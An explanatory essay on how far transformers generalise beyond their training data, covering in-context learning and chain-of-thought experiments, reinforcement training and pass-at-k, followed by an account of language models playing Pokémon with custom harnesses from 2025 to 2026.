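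The difference is easiest to see with a single weight, the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the training data contain only two lines, with slopes 1 and 3. The prompt gives two examples from a new line with slope 2.2, in which an input of 1 gives 2.2 and an input of 2 gives 4.4. The model then has to predict the output for an input of 3, and the right answer is 6.6.

The first calculation assumes that the line is one of the training lines. It averages their slopes *w*ᵢ, giving more weight to lines that fit the examples better:

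slope = Σ *w*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ/2σ²) / Σ e^(−*r*ᵢ/2σ²)

Here *r*ᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that line *i* makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the main experiments. The line with slope 1 has errors of 1.2 and 2.4, so its *r* is 7.2. The line with slope 3 has errors of 0.8 and 1.6, so its *r* is 3.2 and it gets about 3,000 times the weight of the first. The estimated slope is therefore almost exactly 3, and the prediction is 9.0. More examples from the new line would shift even more of the weight to slope 3, which is the wrong slope.

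The second calculation, ridge regression, allows any slope but treats small ones as more likely:

slope = Σ *xy* / (Σ *x*² + σ²) = 11 / 5.25 ≈ 2.10

Its prediction is 6.3, and more examples bring it closer to the right answer.

The first calculation is more accurate on the training lines. Training rewards this accuracy, so one would expect it to push a model towards the first calculation however many tasks there are. Raventós and colleagues found this with up to about 64 tasks, when their transformer did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As they added tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression.

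They then trained for longer on the same tasks and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, extra training generally moved the model towards the first calculation. Above it, extra training moved the model towards ridge regression and improved its performance on unseen tasks, even though the first calculation would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

One possible explanation is that the model can't store tens of thousands of tasks precisely, and a blurred memory of them works like a general method. A smaller transformer did have a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which fits this explanation. But limited memory can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer still did better than the first calculation when the researchers blurred that calculation by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks.

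The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complex. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for functions with 8 weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. If something similar holds for language, a corpus can cover a tiny fraction of possible tasks and still produce a model that solves many of the others. Raventós and colleagues raise this possibility but note that nobody has a clear way to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. They also found that, below the threshold, training on more data from the same tasks made the model worse at new ones.

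### Functions outside the mixture

The new tasks in that study were new only in a limited sense, because they came from the same family of functions as the training tasks. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer of the same size as Garg and colleagues' model on mixtures of two families, then tested it on functions from outside the training families.

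In one mixture, half the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. A model trained on this mixture was about as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so it could identify the kind of function from the examples. Models trained on only one family did poorly on the other, although both consist of linear functions.

A second mixture contained straight lines and waves, and the model fitted either one well. The researchers then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. The predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not even follow the examples in the prompt.

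The training data contained no sums of functions, so adding two functions was also new to the model, and this may not be only a failure to combine known parts. Text is different because it is full of combinations of ideas.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested the model on waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extremely rare ones.

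Garg and colleagues trained a transformer only on small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples. This seems to conflict with the failures above, but a small network of that kind can reproduce a linear function exactly, so linear functions were a special case of the training family. Together, the three studies suggest that transformers can learn a general method for a family of functions, but that the method becomes unreliable outside that family.

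### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

None of these models wrote out any reasoning. Zhao and colleagues designed their miniature language, which has two operations on strings of letters, to test models that do. Each training example contains a string, labels for two operations, the intermediate result and the answer. The strings are four letters long, so there are 456,976 possible strings. The standard model has only about 68,000 parameters.

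The model was perfect on the combinations of operations in its training data, but it answered correctly about 1 per cent of the time on a new combination of the same operations. Its errors closely followed its training. One model had learned only to replace the letters and then move the first letter to the end. Asked to replace the letters of HUSP twice, which should give back HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC as the first step. It then wrote the label for the move instead of the second replacement, and answered HFCU.

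Some answers were correct by accident, because replacing letters and moving them give the same result in either order. A model that applied the two operations in the wrong order still got the right answer, but with the wrong intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues therefore added string reversal, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after moving the letters. A model trained on one order then scored zero on the other. In another test, the model had to reverse a string twice. It got the first reversal right every time, but the final answer only 9 per cent of the time.

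Changing the length was just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored zero on three- and five-letter strings. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model produced a four-letter answer. Models trained only on two-step problems also failed on one-step problems. Changing the format, for example by adding a meaningless token to the question, lowered accuracy gradually.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. Part of their evidence can't support this. In the test they call fully out of distribution, the model trains only on moving letters and then has to replace them. The label for letter replacement never appears in training, so even a person given the same training couldn't work out what it means. The tests with new combinations and new lengths are fairer.

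In his blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects that the model is far too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He argues that the task involves computation but no reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a wrong one. He also notes that the study does not compare the models with people, who rely on templates and struggle outside their own fields too.

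Tests on larger models partly answer the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern of failure. They also fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the miniature language. Both were perfect on the training combinations, but on new combinations of known operations Llama scored 8.5 per cent and Qwen 0.01 per cent. Both also scored zero on one-step problems after learning to do two-step problems perfectly.

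Size therefore does not seem to be the main cause, but the narrow training data could be. The models' training data contained hundreds of thousands of strings but only a handful of combinations of operations. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, models trained on so few tasks also relied on those tasks and failed on new ones. The thresholds from those experiments don't apply directly to a different kind of task, but the two results are consistent. Fine-tuning does not remove the problem, because Llama and Qwen learned what the labels meant from about 3 million examples that all followed the same pattern. The results show that narrow training produces narrow behaviour even in a model with broad earlier training, but not how such a model would perform if someone explained the operations in plain English.

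Training on a few examples of a new combination quickly raised the models' accuracy again. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. It could also mean that the models had already learned reusable parts of the task and lacked only evidence that the parts could occur in another order. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Tracing answers to documents

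Researchers can also start from a model trained on ordinary text and ask which documents contributed to a particular answer. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less probable. This is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so researchers usually estimate the result with an influence function:

influence of document *d* on answer *a* ≈ *g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_d

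The vector *g*_d is the direction of parameter change that makes the document more probable, and *g*ₐ is the same for the answer. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training error rises when the parameters move in each direction. The document has a positive influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. For a large model, *H* is too big to compute exactly, so the scores are approximations.

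Training documents should affect a model's answers differently depending on whether it is recalling a fact or applying a procedure. A model can learn the height of a particular mountain only from documents that give it or allow someone to work it out, and those documents do not help with the height of another mountain. But a worked example of how to find the slope of a line can help with any other line. So if models memorise the answers to mathematical questions, each question should depend on its own documents, as facts do, whereas if they learn procedures, the same documents should matter for many questions.

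*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers searched 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining data for documents that influenced answers to factual questions and to three simple kinds of mathematical problem. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution, with formulas or computer code.

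This study is some of the most direct evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn procedures. However, it covers only simple problems, and it examines only a sample of the training data, so an answer could have come from a document outside the sample. The procedures came from documents that carried out similar reasoning, so the study supports the view that models apply known methods to new numbers. It doesn't test whether they can solve problems for which no document demonstrates a method.

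*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an attempt to teach models procedures directly. The researchers first trained models on abstract, structured data with no meaning in ordinary language, and then on the usual text, code or mathematics. They used algorithmic tasks to study when this helps, and found that it also improved the ordinary training of larger models. The models therefore learned something from the abstract data that was useful for material that looks nothing like it.

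### What reinforcement training adds

The studies above are mostly about what models learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement training, which might teach them new abilities or only make them use existing abilities more often. To find out which, researchers give the trained model and its base model (the version before reinforcement training) many attempts at each problem and compare the results.

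The usual measure is pass-at-*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong.

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement training raises this to 90 per cent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but reduced the range of problems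 it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that this kind of narrowing often happens as training goes on. It also finds that the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning, and concludes that the trained model's abilities come from the base model and do not go beyond it. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results, all well short of what the base model could do with enough attempts. Distillation, in which one model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

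The comparison of reasoning matters because a high pass-at-*k* score can come from luck. If a guess is right one time in 1,000, then 1,000 guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including a right one. A base model that catches up after very many attempts may therefore have guessed some of its answers.

The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write every correct proof. In the strictest sense, then, reinforcement training can't produce any reasoning that the base model couldn't have produced. This claim is only interesting for a realistic number of attempts, and whether it holds may depend on how many are allowed.

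*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, or planned order of problems. A simple calculation shows why the order could matter. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so reinforcement training on this problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. The model solves two-step problems 9 per cent of the time, which is often enough for training to reinforce its successes. If practice on these raises the accuracy of each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 35 per cent of the time.

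The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem. For someone who needs the problem solved, being able to solve it is a new ability. The calculation depends on skill at short problems carrying over to long ones, which did not happen in Zhao and colleagues' miniature language. Training on many different lengths might change that, as training on many tasks changed the models of Raventós and colleagues. Reinforcement training could then add new combinations of existing skills without adding new basic skills.

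### From small models to large ones

A system trained to predict the next item in a sequence can do more than repeat or blend what it has seen, contrary to what some sceptics argue. Garg and colleagues' small model learned by prediction alone, and it worked out new functions far more accurately than the closest match in its training data would allow. Large language models use the same kind of network and learn in a similar way, so training by prediction does not in itself prevent them from learning general procedures.

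Garg and colleagues say their results leave open whether a large model has learned such a procedure for a particular task. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but the model barely learned. Raventós and colleagues' threshold changed with model size, task complexity and training details, so their figure of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks does not give a precise threshold for a model trained on web text.

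Findings on model size also differ. Garg and colleagues found that larger models usually made smaller errors on unfamiliar prompts, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that larger models learned the training patterns faster but failed in the same way outside them. The difference may come from the training data, since Garg and colleagues trained their models on millions of different functions and Zhao and colleagues used only a few combinations of operations. If so, larger models generalise better only when their training data are varied enough.

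Commercial models are large and trained on varied data, so they are better placed to generalise than most of the models in these experiments. But a corpus that is varied overall may have little variety in some areas. It might contain enough kinds of arithmetic for a model to learn a general method, but too few examples of finding a way through a building from pictures. Since nobody can count the tasks in a web corpus, researchers have to test each kind of ability separately.

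## 2025: the first long Pokémon runs

A long video game tests several abilities at once, including navigating a building from pictures and keeping to a plan for many hours. Voyager (2023) was an early attempt to have a language model play one. It used GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build things. GPT-4 received text descriptions of its surroundings, but no pictures, and wrote short programs to control its character. Voyager saved the programs that worked so that later programs could reuse them.

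A neural network can also learn a game purely by practice. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 2 million parameters this way on *Pokémon Red*, with no text from the internet. The player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight strong opponents, the gym leaders. To finish the game, the player must then defeat four more opponents, the Elite Four, and after them the Champion.

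The network received a small grey image of the screen, a record of the places it had visited and a few numbers, such as the health of each Pokémon. At each step it pressed one of seven buttons. It earned 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 points for each new place it reached. It also earned points for healing its Pokémon and raising their levels. The most successful version beat the first gym leader and then reached the cave at Mt. Moon in 98 per cent of attempts, but beat the second gym leader in only 33 per cent.

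The results depended heavily on how the researchers awarded points. Without points for new places, the network reached none of the milestones. With ten times as many points for new places, it did little except explore, and it rarely beat the first gym leader. When it started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur, it never got through Mt. Moon, because it had learned to collect points for healing instead.

A network like this learns everything about the game from practice. A language model starts with the knowledge in its training text, but it has had no practice unless its developers have trained it on the game.

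### The parts of Claude's harness

In February 2025 David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red* on the streaming site Twitch. He told Engadget that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. He told Ars Technica that he had used a general version of Claude with no special training for *Pokémon* (quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *AI can't beat Pokémon*).

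Hershey changed the harness several times. Most parts of the early version made up for something Claude did badly, such as reading the screen. Claude read the text in battles well, but it often could not tell what the small, blocky pictures showed. "Claude’s still not particularly good at understanding what’s on the screen at all", Hershey said in an interview that Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes. The harness therefore sent the game state with each screenshot, as text taken from the game's memory. The text gave Claude its exact position, the name of the area, its money, badges and items, and the health and moves of each Pokémon.

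The world of *Pokémon Red* is a grid of square tiles. The harness also added an overlay marking which tiles the character could walk on, so Claude did not have to recognise walls, tables and trees. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of a trial with three language models in the spring of 2025, reports that without such an overlay the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls.

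A navigator helped with the next problem, planning a route. Claude could name a tile on the screen, and an ordinary program then worked out the shortest path and pressed the buttons. If there was no path, it returned an error message. This made short walks easy, even round corners, but the navigator only covered what was on the screen, so in a cave many screens wide Claude still had to work out which way to go.

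The harness had two kinds of memory because the conversation soon outgrew Claude's context window of 200,000 tokens. When the conversation reached a set number of turns, Claude wrote a summary of recent events, and the harness replaced the conversation with a new one that began with the summary. This let Claude continue what it had been doing a few minutes before. Claude also kept a file of notes on its status, progress, goals and items, which stayed in place until Claude changed it. The notes could preserve a fact, such as the position of a door, for days.

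Claude often missed its own mistakes, so after each summary a second model checked the notes for contradictions, gaps and outdated entries. This model could still miss a false note that agreed with all the others.

The prompt also told Claude not to trust its own knowledge of the game and to rely on its notes. If Claude had followed this instruction fully, the stream would have been a better test of how it handles something new. But no instruction can remove what a model has learned, and viewers could not tell how much of Claude's play came from knowledge of walkthroughs.

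### Three days in a cave

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in a run of about 35,000 actions. The earlier Claude 3.0 Sonnet did not leave the house where the game begins. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the newer model's ability to try several strategies and question its earlier assumptions.

The public stream showed how slow and uneven this progress was. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay from the first weeks of the stream, the first attempt was little more than a test. In the second, Claude won two badges and then repeated the same few actions, without discovering that it had to talk to a character called Bill. Hershey ended that run after 35,000 actions and gave Claude a larger memory system, with separate files for short-term and long-term memory. In the third run, Claude won three badges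 but needed more than 200,000 actions.

The best-known obstacle was Mt. Moon, a multi-level cave between the first gym and the second. Claude kept returning to the same passages, walked along solid walls looking for an exit and tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten. It also chose the route that seemed shortest, which was a dead end, over the longer one that led out.

The essay says Claude took 78 hours to get out, while *Research Notes* gives 69. The two figures probably come from different runs, since Claude needed a little over three days in the second run and a little under three in the third.

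The third run also produced the "blackout strategy". When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player blacks out and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited, a building where Pokémon recover. Claude blacked out inside Mt. Moon and woke up on the side where it had started. But it wrote in its notes that it had already crossed the cave, and it deleted its notes on the route. The critic accepted the false claim and repeated it.

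From then on, Claude treated its presence in the cave as a mistake. It searched outside for a direct road to the next city, but there is no such road, and it ended up in the cave again. Since it could not find the way out, it lost battles on purpose so that the blackout would take it to the far side. It woke up at the same Pokémon Center every time and recorded a success. It did this at least eight times in a row, following a strategy file it had written.

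Each part of the harness worked as intended in this episode. The notes preserved what Claude had written, the summaries carried it forward and the critic enforced consistency, but none of them determined whether the original entry was true. A player without notes might have forgotten the mistake within an hour, but the better memory system kept it in use. Claude still got through the cave slightly faster than before, though the new system added a new kind of failure.

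Other failures began with an incomplete search or a misleading phrase. *Research Notes* describes how Claude marked a house as explored without seeing the back half, which contained the exit it needed, and lost days as a result. In another case, Claude had to walk down the screen to board a ship, but a character had told it to go "up the gangplank", so it wrote in its notes that it should press "up" near the ship. It knew what the phrase means in ordinary English but did not connect it correctly with the picture.

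The Information reported that Hershey had doubted from the start that this model could finish the game. The model never finished it, but *On Getting Unstuck* reports that a later Claude model did.

### Comparisons with a child

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. Its author observed that Claude performed about 12,000 actions in 48 hours, or 250 an hour. At that rate, the 35,000 actions Claude took to earn three badges would take 140 hours. An average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours, according to a website that collects playing times.

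One reader of the essay replied that people get stuck too. At age eight or nine, this reader could not leave the first room, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press "down", and nothing in the picture makes this obvious. Many other children had the same trouble, and a later remake made the carpet stick out. Another reader pointed out that games seem intuitive because their makers test them on people and remove whatever confuses them. The Information's reporter also remembered getting lost in Mt. Moon at age eight.

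The average of 26 hours is also doubtful, because it comes mostly from people who like games enough to record their times and leaves out those who gave up. Pleines and colleagues offer a more exact comparison, though only with skilled players, who needed about 11,000 steps on average to reach Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon. Each step in that experiment lasted 24 frames, or about 0.4 seconds, so the players took about an hour and a quarter. Claude spent more than 50 times as long in Mt. Moon alone.

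The essay's author accepted that people get confused, but said they are much better at getting unstuck because they try something new when a method keeps failing. The blackout strategy supports this. Many children would misunderstand where they had woken up, but few would lose eight times in a row without wondering whether the plan worked. The author also claimed at first that random button presses could finish the game, but withdrew the claim after learning that nobody had finished it that way without human help.

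The essay attributed most of the trouble to poor "executive function", the ability to set goals, rank them and keep track of them. Claude could train its Pokémon or move towards the next town, but it could not combine the two well. A reader suggested instead that Claude's goal-setting might be as good as a person's but look worse because of its weak memory for what it had seen. Watching the stream cannot show which explanation is right, because a player who fails to recognise a passage and a player who has no plan will both walk through it again and again.

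### Gemini finishes Pokémon Blue

Joel Zhang, a software developer with no connection to Google, saw the Claude stream and set up a similar one in which Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*. This game differs from *Pokémon Red* mainly in some of the creatures that appear. Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025 by becoming the Champion.

Accounts of how long Gemini took differ because it finished the game twice. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes both runs. The first began on 28 March and took 813 hours. Zhang was still building the harness during that run, and added parts when Gemini had difficulty. The second began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, and for this one Zhang kept the harness fixed and used a newer version of the model.

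The halved time does not measure how much the model had improved, because the harness, prompt and route also changed. The first run's time includes the hours Gemini struggled without parts of the harness that Zhang added later, while the second run had the complete harness from the start. In the second run, Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional set of caves that may be the hardest in the game, which it had bypassed in the first.

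During the first run, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warned that the two streams did not test the models under the same conditions. Some viewers thought Zhang's interventions amounted to cheating, but he answered that the project was still under development. This is a fair defence, but it means the first run's result was partly due to Zhang, who could see where Gemini was failing and change the software. The second run is better evidence of what Gemini could do without such help, although its harness was still based on what he had learned from the first.

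Zhang's harness relied on text even more than Hershey's. It read the game state from the game's memory and labelled each tile by type, such as water, ground or a tree that the player can cut down. At one stage Zhang removed the pictures, and Gemini played about as well as before. Gemini's completion of the game is therefore evidence about its ability to plan and reason from text, but very little evidence about its ability to read a screen.

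Gemini's harness kept a text map, which addressed the difficulty Claude had in Mt. Moon. Whenever Gemini explored a tile, the harness permanently added the tile's coordinates, type and number of visits to the map. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden, so the map did not reveal the solution to a maze, but Gemini did not have to remember where it had been. Claude had to record this in its notes, in its own words. Gemini's prompt also included an instruction to explore.

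To plan a route, Gemini could call another copy of itself, which Zhang named the pathfinder. It was prompted to work through a path-finding method in its reasoning and check the result against the map. The model did the search itself, whereas Claude's navigator was an ordinary program. The pathfinder often had to process more than 100,000 tokens at once. It found routes of up to 50 actions, or up to 150 in extreme cases, and solved some mazes on the first attempt.

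These routes are better evidence of a general method than most of the run is. Online guides to the game mostly explain its mazes with pictures and written directions, so a memorised guide would probably help little with a long list of coordinates. The cheaper model Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing with the same harness, often failed to find much simpler paths. So the routes depended on the stronger model's ability as well as the map.

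Another copy of Gemini solved boulder puzzles, in which the player pushes rocks onto switches or through holes. Its prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. Zhang added this helper during the first run, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road, a late cave, without it but was making slow progress on the rest. A specialised prompt like this one reduces what the model has to discover for itself. But Gemini had written most of both helpers' prompts, so the knowledge in them did not come entirely from Zhang.

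Zhang's harness also summarised the conversation every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. It kept a list of three main goals, plus entries for exploration and preparation, so that Gemini would keep track of the larger task during a long detour. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same material and criticised the play.

### What Gemini did well and badly

Gemini often pursued a goal for a very long time. In one run it lost to the second gym leader, Misty, whose Pokémon are weak against electric and grass attacks. It then spent more than 24 hours training an electric Pokémon and a grass Pokémon, raised them by about 25 levels in total and won the rematch. In another part of the game, the player has to pay for each visit and may take only 500 steps per visit. Gemini needed 17 visits to collect two required items there in the first run, and 5 in the second.

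The most interesting case for generalisation arose from a fault in the harness. On one sloping road, the character slides south unless something blocks the way. Moving off two of its tiles requires pressing buttons quickly, which the harness's delays made impossible. Gemini landed on one of these tiles and, after about four hours of failed attempts, escaped with Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have visited before.

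*Gemini 2.5* argues that nothing in the training data could have revealed this solution, because no ordinary player ever faces the problem. That seems right about the situation as a whole, but every guide explains what Fly does, and Gemini had to apply that fact to an unusual predicament. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the solution was a new combination of known parts. Gemini also found it after four hours, when it had tried most of the other options, so persistence may explain it as much as insight does.

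Knowledge from walkthroughs could also mislead Gemini. In the original game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake he wants tea, an item the original doesn't have. Gemini confused the two games and spent many hours looking for the tea. For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes, though it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

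Once a mistake like the tea got into the summaries and the list of goals, it was hard to remove. The report calls this "context poisoning". Gemini might then spend hours attempting something impossible, or walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. It also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint to get out of a place, much as Claude had done.

A larger context window did not solve the problem. Gemini can accept more than a million tokens, but when its context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal. If it is right, finding a fact in a long text and using that text to plan are different skills, and summaries are useful long before the window is full.

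Gemini also had trouble in places where the goal looks close but reaching it requires a long detour. In one hideout, an item and the correct staircase both lie to the south, but the player has to set off in another direction to reach them. When Gemini chose one short move at a time, it kept heading towards the goal and failing. The pathfinder, which had to plan the whole route at once, solved the same maze on its first attempt. So the model had the necessary ability, but using it depended on how the harness prompted it.

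Gemini sometimes did not use the help it had. When its Pokémon were weak, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or leave at once, and its play got worse. For example, it went long stretches without calling the pathfinder. The report calls this "panic", which describes the text and behaviour and is not evidence of a feeling.

Even near the end of the second run, with the complete harness, Gemini made time-consuming errors. It needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After some of its defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to its destination.

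### Three models on one harness

The two streams differed in so many ways that viewers could not tell whether Gemini played better than Claude or only had a better harness. *Research Notes* tried to find out by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on much the same harness. *Research Notes* started with a basic version that Hershey had published and added parts one at a time to see what would help.

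Adding grid coordinates to the screenshot made the navigator usable, because the models had not been able to tell which tile was which. Permanent labels let a model mark a door and record where it led, so it no longer forgot buildings it had already visited. But a wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions. Maps that the models drew with text characters were mostly nonsense and probably did more harm than good.

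The harness also coloured the tiles that the model had already visited, to encourage it to try others. This had little effect until the author told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", a programming term for following one path to its end before going back to the last fork. Claude then searched a forest maze fairly systematically but gave up just before the exit. Claude's training data contains a great deal of programming, and the familiar term had apparently triggered a procedure that Claude did not use when the prompt only encouraged it to explore.

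All three models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. At the start of the game, the player has to find a staircase in a bedroom. The models usually walked to the bed or a plant, mistook it for the stairs, and then needed another 50 to 70 actions to find the real ones, more or less by accident. Only o3 ever went straight to the stairs, once in several attempts. Gemini was somewhat better than Claude at recognising buildings and people.

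In its best moments o3 played better than the other two. It remembered the opening of the game correctly and reached the choice of its first Pokémon about as quickly as possible. But it also stuck to its errors more than the others did. It once recorded a position two tiles away from the Pokémon it was supposed to pick up, and searched there for hundreds of actions. Another time it spent 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, on a place it had mistaken for a Pokémon Center. The author thought that o3's better memory for its context made this worse. Claude was quicker to write that its earlier claims had been wrong.

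All three models failed to use correct information that they had. They had learned that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story. They also disputed the name of their location, which came directly from the game's memory, until the prompt included a stern instruction to trust it. In both cases, the models relied on something they had written earlier over correct information from their training or the prompt, so a lack of training data does not explain these errors.

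The author was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude when both used the same harness. If it was not, much of the gap between three badges and a finished game came from Zhang's software. The trial is weak evidence, because it covered only the early part of the game and the author did not report systematic counts. The models also could not be given exactly the same input, because Gemini needed all the text in one block before the picture, while o3 often overlooked information unless it came in a separate message. Cost also limited the number of attempts, since 2,000 steps cost about $30 and were roughly enough to choose a first Pokémon and reach the next town.

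### Steps and hours

Later in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 also finished the game, taking 6,470 steps, far fewer than Gemini. Step counts soon became a common way to compare models.

| Run | Furthest point | Steps | Hours | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's published run | Third badge | about 35,000 | about 140 (estimate) | about 250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Finished | about 106,500 | 813 | about 131 |
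| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Finished | 36,801 | 406.5 | about 91 |
| GPT-5 | Finished | 6,470 | – | – |

By this count, GPT-5 was about 16 times as efficient as Gemini's first run and nearly 6 times as efficient as its second. The gap between the two Gemini runs also depends on the measure, even though they used the same kind of step. The second run took half as long as the first but only about a third as many steps, because each step lasted about 40 seconds instead of about 27. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted much faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro but needed more steps to reach the same goals.

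*Gemini 2.5* warns that a step may not mean the same thing in different harnesses. To walk a character 20 tiles to a door, a model that presses one button per call needs 20 steps, while a model that can name the door as its destination needs one. The second model has not played better, because a program did the walking. The step count may also leave out some work, such as calls to a pathfinder or a critic.

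Human play gives a rough idea of how much a step can contain. The skilled players in Pleines and colleagues' experiment took about 11,000 steps to reach Cerulean City, with at most one button press per step. The researchers estimate that the tasks up to the end of that city make up about a fifth of the game, so the whole game would take at least 55,000 steps at the same pace. GPT-5 finished it in 6,470. Even if it played as efficiently as the human players, each of its steps must have contained, on average, as much play as eight or nine of theirs.

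The number of steps in a run depends on the model's decisions, how many button presses the harness allows per decision, and how much of the route-finding the harness does. It also depends on luck and the choice of route, and most of these results come from only one or two runs. Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Flash avoids the largest of these problems, differences between harnesses, because both models used Zhang's. In 2026 researchers began making standardised comparisons of this kind.

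## November 2025 to May 2026: successive Claude models play the same game

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in *Pokémon Red*, the next four Claude models reached the same part of the game faster but got no further. Hershey kept the stream going and restarted the game for newer models. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first to go much further, reaching Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. Opus 4.6 got there in a fraction of the steps, then made no further progress for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

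These three runs are easier to compare than the Claude and Gemini streams of 2025, because the game was the same and the harness changed much less. When a newer model quickly passes a place that held up an older one for weeks, the most likely reason is the change of model. The models also had trouble at many of the same places, so viewers could compare how each one dealt with the same locked door or boulder.

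The comparison is still far from a controlled experiment. It has only one run per model, and a lucky find could shorten a run by tens of thousands of steps. Hershey also changed parts of the harness between models. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched the stream, and they probably remember the strange moments better than the routine ones. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) is the fullest account. Julian Bradshaw edited the essay, and an unnamed friend of his wrote most of it. The friend admits not following the Opus 4.6 run closely, and other viewers disputed some of the essay's claims in the comments.

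### Changes to the harness

Hershey kept a list of his changes, and Levine quotes part of the entry for Opus 4.5. Some floors have arrow tiles, which send the player spinning across the room. The navigator sometimes planned routes over these tiles, and Claude could not tell when it had. Hershey made the navigator treat arrow tiles and teleport tiles as obstacles, and made the harness wait until the character stopped spinning before taking the next screenshot. He also added support for Surf, a move that lets the player cross water.

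By the Opus 4.7 run, Hershey had also removed the critic (the second model that checked Claude's notes), a set of hints about how to read the screen, and some of the general advice in the prompt. He had lifted limits on memory files and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze takes these changes as a sign that Anthropic was gradually finding out which supports it could remove.

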